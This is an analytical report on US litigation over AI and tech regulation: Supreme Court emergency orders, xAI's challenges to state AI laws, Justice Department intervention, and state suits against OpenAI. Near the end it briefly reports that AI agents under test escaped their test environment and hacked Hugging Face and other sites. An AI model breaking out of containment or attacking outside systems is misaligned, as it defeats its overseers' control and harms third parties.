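| Freeze on foreign aid | Washington, D.C. | 18 | Still suspended |
| Deportations to third countries | Massachusetts | 27 | Still suspended |
| Government efficiency team's access to Social Security records | Maryland | 35 | Thrown out on appeal |
| Mass layoffs at federal agencies | Northern California | 36 | Thrown out on appeal |
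| Layoffs at the Education Department | Massachusetts | 38 | Withdrawn by agreement |

The Supreme Court stayed six of the 34 injunctions, and none of those six was back in force by June 2026. In practice, a stay usually ended the plaintiffs' protection.

Winning a stay does not mean the government will win the case. The Court later struck down Trump's emergency tariffs and the citizenship order after full argument.

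### Does an unexplained order bind other judges?

A stay suspends the order in the case before the Court, but its effect on other cases is less clear. In May 2025 the Court let Trump keep members of two federal labor boards out of office while they sued over their firing. A trial judge in Maryland then reinstated three fired members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and the Fourth Circuit declined to intervene.

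In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the Supreme Court suspended the reinstatement on July 23, writing that the May order "squarely controlled" the new case. The justices added that interim orders don't settle who is right, but do "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases". Equitable discretion is a judge's freedom to decide whether an injunction is appropriate. Kagan objected in dissent that the May order had contained little reasoning.

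A month later the Court went further. In April it had suspended an order to pay education grants because disputes over grant money probably belonged in a special court for claims against the government. Judge William Young in Boston nevertheless ordered the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to restore research grants it had canceled. Solicitor General John Sauer called this kind of ruling part of "a lower-court free-for-all" (Howe 2025, *Trump administration urges Supreme Court to pause order requiring payment of grants*).

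In *NIH v. American Public Health Association*, the justices voted 5 to 4 to suspend Young's order on the $783 million in grants. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Kavanaugh, rebuked lower court judges for defying the Court. Jackson compared the majority's approach to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go.

But the justices disagreed about how broadly their April order applied. According to SCOTUSblog's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), four would have suspended Young's whole ruling and four would have left all of it in place. Barrett cast the deciding vote on each part, so the grants stayed canceled but Young's ruling against the agency's guidance stayed in effect.

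Judges on the full Fourth Circuit had a similar disagreement in April 2026, in the Social Security case from the table. In its order, the Supreme Court had stated the test for a stay and said that the government met it. Nobody outside the Court knew which of the government's three arguments had persuaded the justices: that the plaintiffs lacked standing, that there was no final agency action to challenge, or that the policy was lawful.

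The Fourth Circuit threw out the injunction because it found no irreparable harm, but held that the plaintiffs had standing. If the justices had relied on standing, the appeals court contradicted them without knowing it. Vladeck recounts in *Ideology and Shadow Docket Precedent* that six Republican appointees wrote or joined an opinion that interim orders "bind lower courts at the preliminary stage in like cases". Six Democratic appointees dissented, and one of them, James Wynn, argued that the reach of an order without reasoning "extends no further than its result".

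#### The case for the orders

The best-known defense of the emergency docket is *Interim Orders, the Presidency, and Judicial Supremacy* (Goldsmith, 2025). Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, studied 18 orders from the first seven months of Trump's second term. Trial judges were blocking presidential policies on an unprecedented scale, and ordinary appeals were too slow for the Supreme Court to supervise them. Goldsmith argues that interim orders let the Court guide all the lower courts early. The administration won the vast majority of these cases, but he does not think the Court was appeasing a lawbreaking president.

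Kavanaugh argues that when judges disagree about a major federal rule, the Supreme Court should decide whether the rule applies while the litigation continues, so that the answer is the same everywhere. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson of the Fourth Circuit wrote that courts risk arbitrary decisions if they grant stays too often and anarchy if they grant them too rarely.

#### The case against

In *Emergency Orders as Precedents*, Vladeck argues that a judge cannot tell whether two cases are alike without knowing why the justices ruled as they did. Suppose the Court let the government enforce a federal AI rule against one developer and gave no reasons. The justices might have thought the rule was lawful, or only that the developer had sued in the wrong court. A judge hearing the next developer's case should follow the order if the justices thought the rule was lawful, but might be free to ignore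 it if they thought only that the first developer had sued in the wrong court. Justice Alito said in a 2021 speech that a ruling on an emergency application is not a precedent.

Vladeck's argument is strong against treating unexplained orders as binding, but weaker against issuing them at all. Some court has to decide whether a policy applies while a case is pending. If the Supreme Court didn't, a trial judge or an appeals panel would, and they can also act without explanation. Goldsmith's defense mostly concerns whether the Court should intervene, and another of his essays, *Nonsense and Sense About Supreme Court Interim Orders* in Executive Functions, treats the lack of explanation as a serious complaint.

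Trial judges who ignore an interim Supreme Court order now risk a quick reversal and a public rebuke, so many will follow one even if they doubt they have to. This could matter a lot for state AI laws, because even a brief order would influence judges in California, New York and Illinois at once.

### Texas in 2022 and Mississippi in 2025

The Court has already handled emergency requests about state technology laws. NetChoice filed two of them after winning before a trial judge and then losing at the Fifth Circuit.

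In *NetChoice v. Paxton*, a trial judge blocked Texas's law limiting how platforms could remove users' posts, and the Fifth Circuit suspended that ruling in May 2022 without explanation. NetChoice and another trade group applied to the Supreme Court two days later. Eighteen days after they applied, on May 31, the Court restored the block by 5 votes to 4, also without explanation. Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Gorsuch, wrote in dissent that the legal question was new and that a state should not need federal judges' permission before its laws take effect. Kagan also dissented but did not join their opinion.

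The Fifth Circuit upheld the law that September but put its ruling on hold while NetChoice sought Supreme Court review. NetChoice thus kept the law blocked for more than two years, until the *Moody* decision in July 2024, without a final ruling that it was unconstitutional.

On June 18, 2025, the trial judge in *NetChoice v. Fitch* blocked Mississippi from enforcing its age-check law for social media against NetChoice's members. The Fifth Circuit suspended that order, and on July 21 NetChoice asked the Supreme Court to reinstate it. The Court refused on August 14, which left the law enforceable 57 days after the trial judge had blocked it.

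Kavanaugh agreed with that result but thought the law was probably unconstitutional. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Fitch*, Kavanaugh (2025) listed seven other trial judges who had blocked similar state laws. He still voted against NetChoice because he thought it had "not sufficiently demonstrated that the balance of harms and equities favors it". To support this, he cited only three pages of Mississippi's brief.

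The full Court gave no reasons in either case, so any explanation for the different outcomes is partly guesswork. The Texas law would have changed how platforms handled billions of posts, whereas Mississippi argued that other sites had operated under its law for more than a year and that NetChoice had found no one with a complaint, as SCOTUSblog reported. The Court had also strengthened the states' position in June 2025, both in *CASA* and in its ruling on age checks for pornographic sites. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, suggests that Mississippi's law also mattered less to the justices because a state law raises no concern about national uniformity.

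*Fitch* is bad news for AI developers that hope to challenge state safety laws, because even a company with a strong free speech claim might have to comply for years while its case continues. California could make Mississippi's argument, since the largest developers already operate under SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect yet, so a developer challenging those could more plausibly compare its position to NetChoice's in 2022.

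A developer would also have arguments that NetChoice lacked. For example, if a state forced it to publish a report that revealed trade secrets, a later victory could not make them secret again. The developer could also point out that one state's rules can affect a model's users everywhere. The justices have not considered either argument in a case about an AI law.

In both the Mississippi case and the 2026 app store case, the Supreme Court left the Fifth Circuit's decision in place. A developer that wins before a trial judge but loses at the court of appeals may therefore get no relief from the Supreme Court, which makes the choice of circuit more important than the choice of judge. But trial judges in the Fifth Circuit have still blocked similar laws since *Fitch*. In December 2025, judges in Texas and Louisiana ruled against the app store law and a Louisiana social media law.

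### No AI case so far

No dispute over an AI law seems to have reached the emergency docket by early December 2026. By early April 2026, SCOTUSblog's *Interim Docket* had listed 43 applications for the term that began in October 2025, and none concerned an AI law or an AI developer's models. Google appeared on the list, but in a dispute over its app store. Anthropic could have asked the justices to suspend the Pentagon's remaining designation after the D.C. Circuit refused to do so in April, but it appears not to have tried.

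One application on the list raised almost the same legal question as SB 53. In late 2025, business groups asked the Court to block two California laws that require companies to publish climate-related reports, arguing that the state was compelling companies to speak. The groups withdrew the request on November 18, the day the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked one of the laws. The justices therefore did not decide whether a state can make companies publish reports about their own risks while a free speech challenge is pending.

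## How have court challenges to state AI laws gone so far?

No judge has yet ruled on a state law about catastrophic AI risk. The closest tests so far are three federal lawsuits that xAI filed between December 2025 and July 2026, against California over its law on training data, Colorado over algorithmic discrimination, and Minnesota over fake nude images. Whenever trial judges ruled on a request to block one of these laws, they denied it. But xAI has done better than those rulings suggest, because Colorado repealed its law and a federal appeals court put Minnesota's on hold.

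| | California | Colorado | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Summaries of training data | Algorithmic discrimination | AI "nudification" tools |
| xAI sued on | December 29, 2025 | April 9, 2026 | July 27, 2026 |
| Time since the law's enactment | 15 months | About 23 months | 81 days |
| Time left before it took effect | 3 days | 82 days | 5 days |
| Federal government's role | Not a party | Joined as a party | Filed a statement |
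| Trial judge's ruling | Refused to block the law | None on the merits | Refused twice to block the law |
| Latest known result | Appeal pending in late November | State repealed the law in May | Appeals court blocked enforcement on October 2 |

### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 requires developers that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal material. The requirement applies to models released as far back as January 2022. It doesn't expressly require a searchable list of individual works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). An illustrator might therefore learn which image collections xAI used to train its chatbot, Grok, but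 not whether they included a particular drawing.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in the Central District of California three days before the state's AI training data law took effect on January 1, 2026. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It argued that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague to obey.

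xAI's trade secrets claim depends on whether AB 2013 makes a company reveal anything secret. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic posted fairly general summaries of their training data instead of suing. If Attorney General Bonta accepts those summaries, xAI will have to explain why its own would reveal more. xAI's best argument is that the law covers models released before the law existed, when the company had more reason to expect it could keep the details private.

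On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal, an Obama appointee, denied xAI a preliminary injunction against California's AI training data law (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He wrote that xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry made it hard to find that the company was likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The ruling rests partly on a lack of evidence, which xAI could supply later in the case with details about its own datasets.

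#### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the main dispute is over how strictly judges should review a law that makes a company publish information. There are three candidates:

- **Strict scrutiny**, which xAI wants. The state must have a compelling reason for the law, and the law can't go further than it needs to. Few laws survive this test.
- **Intermediate scrutiny**, which Bernal applied. The state needs a substantial interest and a law that fits it reasonably well.
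- **The *Zauderer* test**, which California wants and which takes its name from a 1985 Supreme Court case. A state can make businesses disclose uncontroversial facts if the requirement reasonably serves a legitimate interest and isn't too burdensome.

The level of scrutiny matters for the frontier safety laws because they also work mainly by disclosure. If the Ninth Circuit adopted strict scrutiny in a broad ruling, the transparency rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law would all be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Intermediate scrutiny would also give companies a stronger basis for suing. A win for xAI on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten AB 2013 but affect other laws less. SB 53, for example, lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

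xAI also wants judges to limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or at least to speech that proposes a sale. Neither description fits a report on whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Sokhansanj thinks some of the company's other speech arguments are weak, such as its claim that the law's exemptions for security and defense systems discriminate by content. But Sokhansanj also thinks the speech theories are aimed more at appeals courts, or even the Supreme Court, than at a trial judge.

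xAI has one good reason to expect a sympathetic hearing. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled for X, the social network that xAI now owns, after a trial judge had ruled against it. That case concerned a California law requiring platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, and the court treated those reports as compelled speech on controversial subjects. California can answer that the source and size of a dataset are plain facts. The closer a disclosure comes to asking for a company's opinion, the weaker that answer gets, and parts of SB 53 ask developers to assess how dangerous their models are.

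On July 22, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) and 28 scholars and civil society groups filed a brief supporting California. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a separate brief, filed the same day, that argued the public needs to know more about how AI systems work. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for the nonprofit, told Transformer that the courts would probably side with California, and a spokesman for another group on the nonprofit's brief put xAI's chances at "probably pretty low". Both support California, and the 2024 ruling for X is a reason to be less confident than they are.

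On November 18 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's decision, and by November 28 the court had not published a ruling. AB 2013 stayed in force, so xAI's loss before the trial judge had by then left it without the protection it wanted for almost nine months.

### Colorado's discrimination law

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9, 2026, over the state's 2024 AI Act, which was due to take effect on June 30. The act required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers also had to disclose how they trained their systems and what risks of discrimination might arise.

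In its lawsuit, xAI argued that the Colorado AI Act compelled speech and favored certain viewpoints, regulated businesses outside Colorado, was unconstitutionally vague, and violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, relying only on equal protection. It made two arguments:

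- The act *compelled* discrimination. It made companies liable if their systems produced worse results for some groups, even unintentionally, so the department argued that developers would have to adjust outputs by race or sex to avoid being sued.
- The act *allowed* discrimination, because it exempted systems whose only purpose was to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

The first argument is more serious. Federal employment law has long made employers liable for unintentional disparities of this kind, and the Supreme Court has never held that this is unconstitutional. But Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2009 that the Court would eventually have to decide whether such liability is consistent with equal protection. The second argument has a more basic problem, because the equal protection guarantee restricts governments, and a state is not usually responsible for private conduct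 it leaves unregulated.

No judge ruled on either argument. xAI agreed to wait until Weiser had finished writing rules under the act before asking for a preliminary injunction, and Weiser agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until a judge had ruled on that request. On April 27, three days after the Justice Department intervened, the court granted the two sides' joint request to pause the case. The judge made no finding against the law, though some reports called the pause an injunction.

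The legislature then repealed the act in May and replaced it with the lighter law on automated decisions, which drops the duty to prevent discrimination.

The repeal came about a month after xAI filed its lawsuit, but the act was in trouble long before then. Weiser and Governor Jared Polis had both criticized it publicly, and legislators had already postponed it because they could not agree on how to amend it. The regular session ended in mid-May, so they had to change the law by then or let it take effect. The lawsuit and the federal intervention probably helped people who already wanted a weaker law, but the public record doesn't show how much.

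The repeal also left little for the court to decide, because federal judges don't rule on moot claims, and a challenge to a law usually becomes moot when the legislature repeals it. xAI could try to challenge the replacement, but the Justice Department's equal protection theory would have much less basis. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a July 2026 federal proposal aimed at ideology in state AI laws still singled out Colorado's law, even though the state had already repealed it.

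A company that wants a quick result may care who defends the law as well as which judge hears the case. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, doubted the act he was defending and agreed to a truce within three weeks, while Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, opposed xAI at every step.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools

Minnesota's law bars website operators, software developers and others from letting users turn a photo of an identifiable person into a realistic image showing an intimate body part that the original didn't show, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The state enacted it on May 7, 2026, with 197 legislators in favor and one against. Penalties run up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages.

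xAI sued Ellison on July 27, five days before the law took effect on August 1. The company's main complaint was about liability. It argued that a platform would be liable whenever a user managed to create a banned image, whether or not the platform knew or had tried to prevent it, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, explains. xAI said it already forbade users to make such images and had sued some who got around its safeguards. It argued that the ban covered too much lawful speech, and it was not alone in worrying about that. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, also thought that some of the wording went too far.

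#### Why delay cost xAI the injunction

Two days after suing, xAI asked for a temporary restraining order. Judge Donovan Frank, a Clinton appointee, denied the request on July 31. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) noted that xAI had filed its motion nearly three months after the law was signed and three days before it took effect, which suggested "that harm is not immediate".

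Frank also refused a preliminary injunction on September 4. Frank did not decide whether xAI was likely to win, which is the first part of the *Winter* test, and ruled only on the other parts. Frank reasoned that xAI would have sued sooner if it had really feared irreparable harm, and that its delay "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

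Frank wrote that the balance of hardships tipped "steeply" toward the state and that the free speech question could wait. On the hardships, Frank cited a study that estimated users made about 3 million sexualized images, including roughly 23,000 of children, in the 11 days after a social media site launched an AI image-editing tool (Klasfeld, 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*).

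The court's decision to skip the question of whether xAI was likely to win made a large difference, because a plaintiff who is likely to win on free speech has usually also shown irreparable harm. xAI didn't get the benefit of that rule, and its delay counted against its claim of irreparable harm.

Frank's approach is defensible, because a company that sues days before a deadline leaves the state hardly any time to respond and pushes the judge to decide a hard constitutional question in a hurry. But the date of a lawsuit is weak evidence of whether a $500,000 penalty would discourage lawful speech once the law applied. Delay also doesn't always matter this much. In California, xAI waited far longer, suing 15 months after the governor signed AB 2013, and Bernal ruled against it, reportedly because its case was weak.

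Two earlier suits over election deepfakes show the same thing more clearly because they shared a plaintiff. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, sued California in September 2024, on the day the governor signed a law against deceptive election deepfakes. A federal judge in Sacramento blocked most of the law about two weeks later. Kohls also challenged Minnesota's election deepfake law, together with a state legislator, but the judge found that Kohls lacked standing and that the legislator had waited too long. That ruling gave xAI some warning about delay before it sued, and Frank cited it when he refused xAI's first request.

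#### The Eighth Circuit's one-sentence order

xAI appealed on the day it lost. On October 2 the Eighth Circuit granted the company an injunction for the length of the appeal. The order was a single sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), which relayed a report by CBS Minnesota.

The order is hard to interpret. The judges may have disagreed with Frank's finding of delay, which xAI disputed in its appeal. They may also have thought that the law probably violates the First Amendment, a question Frank had not decided. In the Eighth Circuit, a plaintiff who wants to block a state statute normally has to show that it is likely to win, so the judges presumably had some view of the free speech claim. Nobody outside the court knows what that view was, so a state legislator who wants to write a narrower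 ban has no guidance from the order.

News reports that the court had put the ban on hold probably overstated the order's scope. xAI had asked Frank to stop Ellison from enforcing the law against xAI. If the appeals court granted the same relief, the state can still pursue the many smaller apps that exist only to undress people in photos. An injunction against the attorney general also doesn't stop victims from suing on their own, although they would have to persuade a judge that the law is constitutional.

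The law applied to xAI for two months before the appeals court stepped in.

### What the Justice Department has done

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force in a January 9, 2026 memo, as President Trump's December order had called for, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026).

The Justice Department has done little in court since then. Both of its known actions against state AI laws supported lawsuits that xAI had already filed, and it doesn't seem to have sued a state over an AI law on its own. In Colorado it became a party and filed its own complaint. Its press statement did not mention the task force, but Cooper and colleagues think the move may well have come from the president's order. The choice of target fits that view, since Colorado's act was the only state AI law that the order singled out, as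 Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted.

The legal theory in the department's Colorado complaint fits the December order less well. The order told the task force to argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with federal regulations, and the complaint made neither argument. The reason may be partly procedural. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the attorney general join a private lawsuit about the denial of equal protection on grounds such as race or sex, if the attorney general certifies that the case is of general public importance. That gives the department an easy way to join a case about algorithmic discrimination. A challenge to SB 53 would probably not raise an equal protection issue of this kind, so the department would have to persuade the judge to let it join on other grounds or bring its own suit.

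The department took a smaller step in Minnesota, where it filed a statement of interest on August 18, the day before Frank held a hearing. Such a statement lets the government comment on a case without becoming a party. The department invoked the December order, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), but took no position on whether Frank should grant the injunction. It argued that Minnesota's definition of an intimate part was broader than the federal one and would cover a generated image of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool". It also warned that excessive state rules could harm national and economic security.

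The swimming pool example is a fair criticism of the drafting and supports xAI's argument that the law covers too much. But a state law isn't invalid just because it goes further than federal law. Frank ruled against xAI 17 days later.

The administration has also been slow to say which laws it objects to. The December order required the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws by March 11, 2026, but the department had not done so by late April. The list was supposed to guide the task force. In November the Justice Department announced another AI task force, which coordinates criminal and civil enforcement against misuse of AI and does not focus on state regulation (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

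It is hard to show that federal support changed any result. The Colorado truce came three days after the department joined, but Weiser had his own reasons to want one. In Minnesota the company lost despite the department's support, then won on appeal for reasons nobody has explained.

### Did xAI go to friendly courts?

xAI mostly could not choose which court would hear its challenges to state AI laws. A challenge to a state law normally has to go to a federal court in that state, and xAI sued all three attorneys general in their own states. Colorado and Minnesota each have only one federal district, so the company had no choice of district there.

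California has four federal judicial districts. xAI sued in the Central District, which includes Los Angeles, although its main office was in Palo Alto, in the Northern District. It may have preferred the Los Angeles judges, but the available evidence doesn't establish that, and it didn't get a conservative judge. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* has the words "action seeking statewide relief" on its cover. The Judicial Conference's 2024 guidance on random assignment covers cases like this one. The case was in the district's Western Division, but the assigned judge, Bernal, usually sits in Riverside, in the Eastern Division, which suggests that the judge was drawn from the whole district.

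xAI lost all three requests that led to a ruling, each before a trial judge appointed by a Democratic president. Three rulings by two judges on two quite different laws are too few to say that the judges' backgrounds mattered. Bernal faulted the company's evidence and Frank its timing, and a judge appointed by a Republican could have made either criticism.

The circuit is a more plausible source of advantage. Republican presidents appointed nearly all of the Eighth Circuit's active judges, and xAI won its only court order blocking a state AI law there. But xAI sued in that circuit because Minnesota is in it. Minnesota's ban was the first of its kind in the country, so xAI could not have challenged a similar law in another circuit.

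The order of the lawsuits doesn't show much strategy either. xAI sued over each law as its effective date approached, first January 1, then June 30, then August 1. It therefore sued in California before the Eighth Circuit, whereas a company choosing circuits carefully might have started with the Eighth and brought that ruling to California.

xAI sued only over AB 2013, although SB 53 also took effect in January 2026 and covers xAI as a company that trains the largest models. AB 2013 was the better target for a challenger because it reaches back to old models and lacks SB 53's protection for trade secrets. It was also politically easier to attack, since a company that sues over a safety law like SB 53 has to explain why it objects to reporting catastrophes. If xAI wins a broad ruling on AB 2013, every federal trial judge in California will have to apply that ruling to SB 53, which will weaken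 it too.

This record comes from one company, xAI, which is unusually willing to sue. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their training-data summaries and did not sue. A trade association with members in many states, or a company that timed its suits more carefully, might do better than xAI has.

### No suits yet over SB 53 or the RAISE Act

Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53 in its first eleven months, and no challenge to New York's RAISE Act or the Illinois law had surfaced by early December 2026. In July, Transformer identified the appeal over AB 2013 as the threat to all three laws.

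The largest AI developers likely have multiple reasons for not suing over SB 53. Several of them wrote safety plans voluntarily before the law required them, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for companies of this size, and there has been no public enforcement action to fight so far. A lawsuit would also attract attention that a company accused of carelessness would rather avoid.

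A developer that changed its mind and challenged SB 53 now would have trouble getting a preliminary injunction, because it would have to explain why a burden it had lived with for almost a year had become an emergency. It would be in a better position if the state tried to penalize it, since it could then raise a constitutional defense without showing urgency.

Developers can still challenge the New York and Illinois laws before they take effect on January 1, 2027, but waiting could weaken their case there too. In a 1985 trademark case, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, held that a bank had undercut its claim of urgency by waiting more than ten weeks to ask for an injunction. A developer could answer that a law does no harm before it takes effect, and that a judge might have dismissed an earlier suit as premature. That answer is stronger for New York's new filing requirements, whose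 details depend partly on rules an office can still write, than for reporting duties that have been on the books since March.

If xAI followed its pattern from California and Minnesota, it would sue over the RAISE Act in the last week of December, nine months after Governor Hochul signed the final version. In Minnesota, Judge Frank counted a delay of less than three months against the company.

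## Could state courts set safety rules for AI developers?

In the xAI cases, a developer asked federal judges to stop states from regulating AI. Since June 2026, ten states and a group of nonprofits have instead asked state judges to impose safety requirements on developers. The states and nonprofits rely on general laws, written long before ChatGPT, against deceptive business practices and public nuisances.

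A judge in California has the best chance of setting a rule that matters nationally, because most large developers have their headquarters there. Judges elsewhere can control what a company offers in their state, but would have a harder time controlling how it trains models in San Francisco.

| Who sued | Date in 2026 | State court | Main legal basis | Broadest order sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
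| Florida | June 1 | Highlands County | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, nuisance | No new OpenAI models without independent guardrails |
| Eight other states | October 14 | One in each state | Consumer protection | A halt to advanced testing at OpenAI until it adds safeguards |
| Four nonprofits | November 12 | San Francisco | Unfair competition | A halt to frontier development at five companies |
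| California | November 16 | San Francisco | Unfair competition, nuisance | An end to unsafe testing at OpenAI |

### Why states sue at home

A state attorney general who sues under state law usually wants a local jury. That is why the eight states filed separately in October, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. New Mexico's suit against Meta shows how a state can benefit from suing in its own courts. The state kept the suit, which it brought under state law, out of federal court. By August 2026 it had won a $375 million penalty from a jury and a $567 million order to repair a public nuisance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

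State courts also have looser requirements for plaintiffs. The federal standing requirement applies only in federal courts, and judges in many states presume irreparable harm when the government sues to enforce a statute.

An attorney general can often choose the county too, because a product like ChatGPT has users in all of them. Florida sued in Highlands County, a mostly rural county in the middle of the state, on the ground that thousands of ChatGPT users live there. Arkansas, Nebraska and West Virginia also filed outside their capital's county. They may have wanted different jurors, or just a less crowded court.

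### Removal and remand

A defendant can move some cases from state to federal court without anyone's permission, a step called removal. The company files a notice in the federal court that covers the same area within 30 days of receiving the complaint, and the state court must then stop work on the case.

A company can remove a case from state to federal court only if the plaintiff could have filed it in federal court. For a private lawsuit, it is often enough that the two sides are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. That route isn't available when a state attorney general sues on the state's behalf, because a state is not a citizen of any state. The company then usually has to show that the claim itself arises under federal law, and a federal defense isn't enough. Even if OpenAI had an excellent argument that federal law preempts a Florida law, it could still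 have to make that argument in Florida state court.

A federal judge who finds at any point before final judgment that the court lacks jurisdiction must remand the case, or send it back to state court. In January 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Royal Canin v. Wullschleger* that a plaintiff who drops the federal claims after removal is entitled to return to state court.

Congress has barred appeals from most remand orders, even when the judge made an obvious legal mistake. Otherwise the two sides could spend years arguing about which court should hear the case before any court reached the merits. One exception, for companies that say they were acting for a federal officer, has led to such a delay. Baltimore sued oil companies over climate change in a Maryland court in 2018. The companies used the exception to appeal, and the fight over removal lasted until 2023.

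A developer that sells to the government could also try to move a state lawsuit to federal court by arguing that it was acting for a federal officer. But the Supreme Court held in 2007, in a case about cigarette testing, that a company does not act for a federal officer just by following federal rules, however closely an agency supervises it. A developer that tests experimental models for its own research would have trouble showing that it was acting for a federal officer.

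The bar on appeals favors the states. A company can't appeal a remand to state court, but a state that is denied one can raise the issue later, when it appeals another ruling. Florida did this in its dispute with Snap, the company behind Snapchat (Minsky, 2025, *Fla. Urges 11th Circ. To Remand Snap Inc. Suit To State Court*).

### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and chief executive Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The ten counts include negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and Uthmeier is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida's Office of the Attorney General alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and addicted children.

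Florida's lawyers wrote the complaint to keep the case in state court. They relied exclusively on Florida law and "expressly disavowed and disclaimed" any federal claim. In the fourth count, however, they alleged that OpenAI had committed an unfair practice under state law by collecting data from children under 13 without the parental notice and consent that a federal children's privacy rule requires. On July 2 OpenAI removed the case to federal court, arguing that this count made the whole suit a federal matter.

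The federal privacy statute lets state attorneys general sue under it in federal court, so Florida could have brought a federal claim. Instead, it brought a state claim and used the federal rule only as the standard for judging that claim.

A removed case goes to the federal court for the same area, so Florida's choice of county also determined which federal court would hear the case if OpenAI removed it. The suit went to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce (Breckenridge, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*). Cannon is a Trump appointee and Uthmeier a Republican, yet Florida asked to return the case to state court eight days after the removal. The state called OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" (Mealey's, 2026, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*). Florida evidently preferred its own court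 to a federal judge from the same side of politics.

By September 10 the federal court had sent the case back. The judge gave two reasons, according to Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026):

- A federal court has no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims just because they rest on a violation of federal law.
- Complete preemption does not apply. Under this doctrine, a few federal statutes, such as the one on employee benefit plans, displace state law so thoroughly that judges treat a state claim as a federal one.

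The result was predictable, because in 1986 the Supreme Court sent a similar case back to state court. In that case, parents had sued a drug company for negligence and relied partly on a federal labeling law. The Supreme Court allows an exception when a state claim depends on a disputed federal question that matters to the federal system as a whole. OpenAI apparently had this exception in mind when it told the court that applying the privacy rule to AI services was a novel question.

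The removal delayed Florida's case by about ten weeks, and no judge considered whether ChatGPT was safe. OpenAI can still argue in state court that the privacy statute preempts the fourth count because the statute bars states from imposing inconsistent liability. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in 2022 for state requirements that matched the federal ones, but its rulings don't bind Florida judges.

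### Florida's request to stop new models

On September 28 Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, bar minors in Florida from using ChatGPT, and limit the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of first-person language.

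This went far beyond the original lawsuit. In June, Florida had asked the court to declare ChatGPT a public nuisance, restrict the collection of children's data and stop OpenAI from misrepresenting the product as safe, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The state had asked the court to end these practices "in the State of Florida" and had not mentioned halting model development.

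The difference was the summer's security incidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Uthmeier's motion cites this attack and others, including one on the coding service RubyGems and attempted hacks of US government websites.

Uthmeier also used OpenAI's own calls for regulation against it. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," his office wrote. This is a weak legal argument, because a company can sincerely want a rule that binds every lab and still object to an order that binds only itself.

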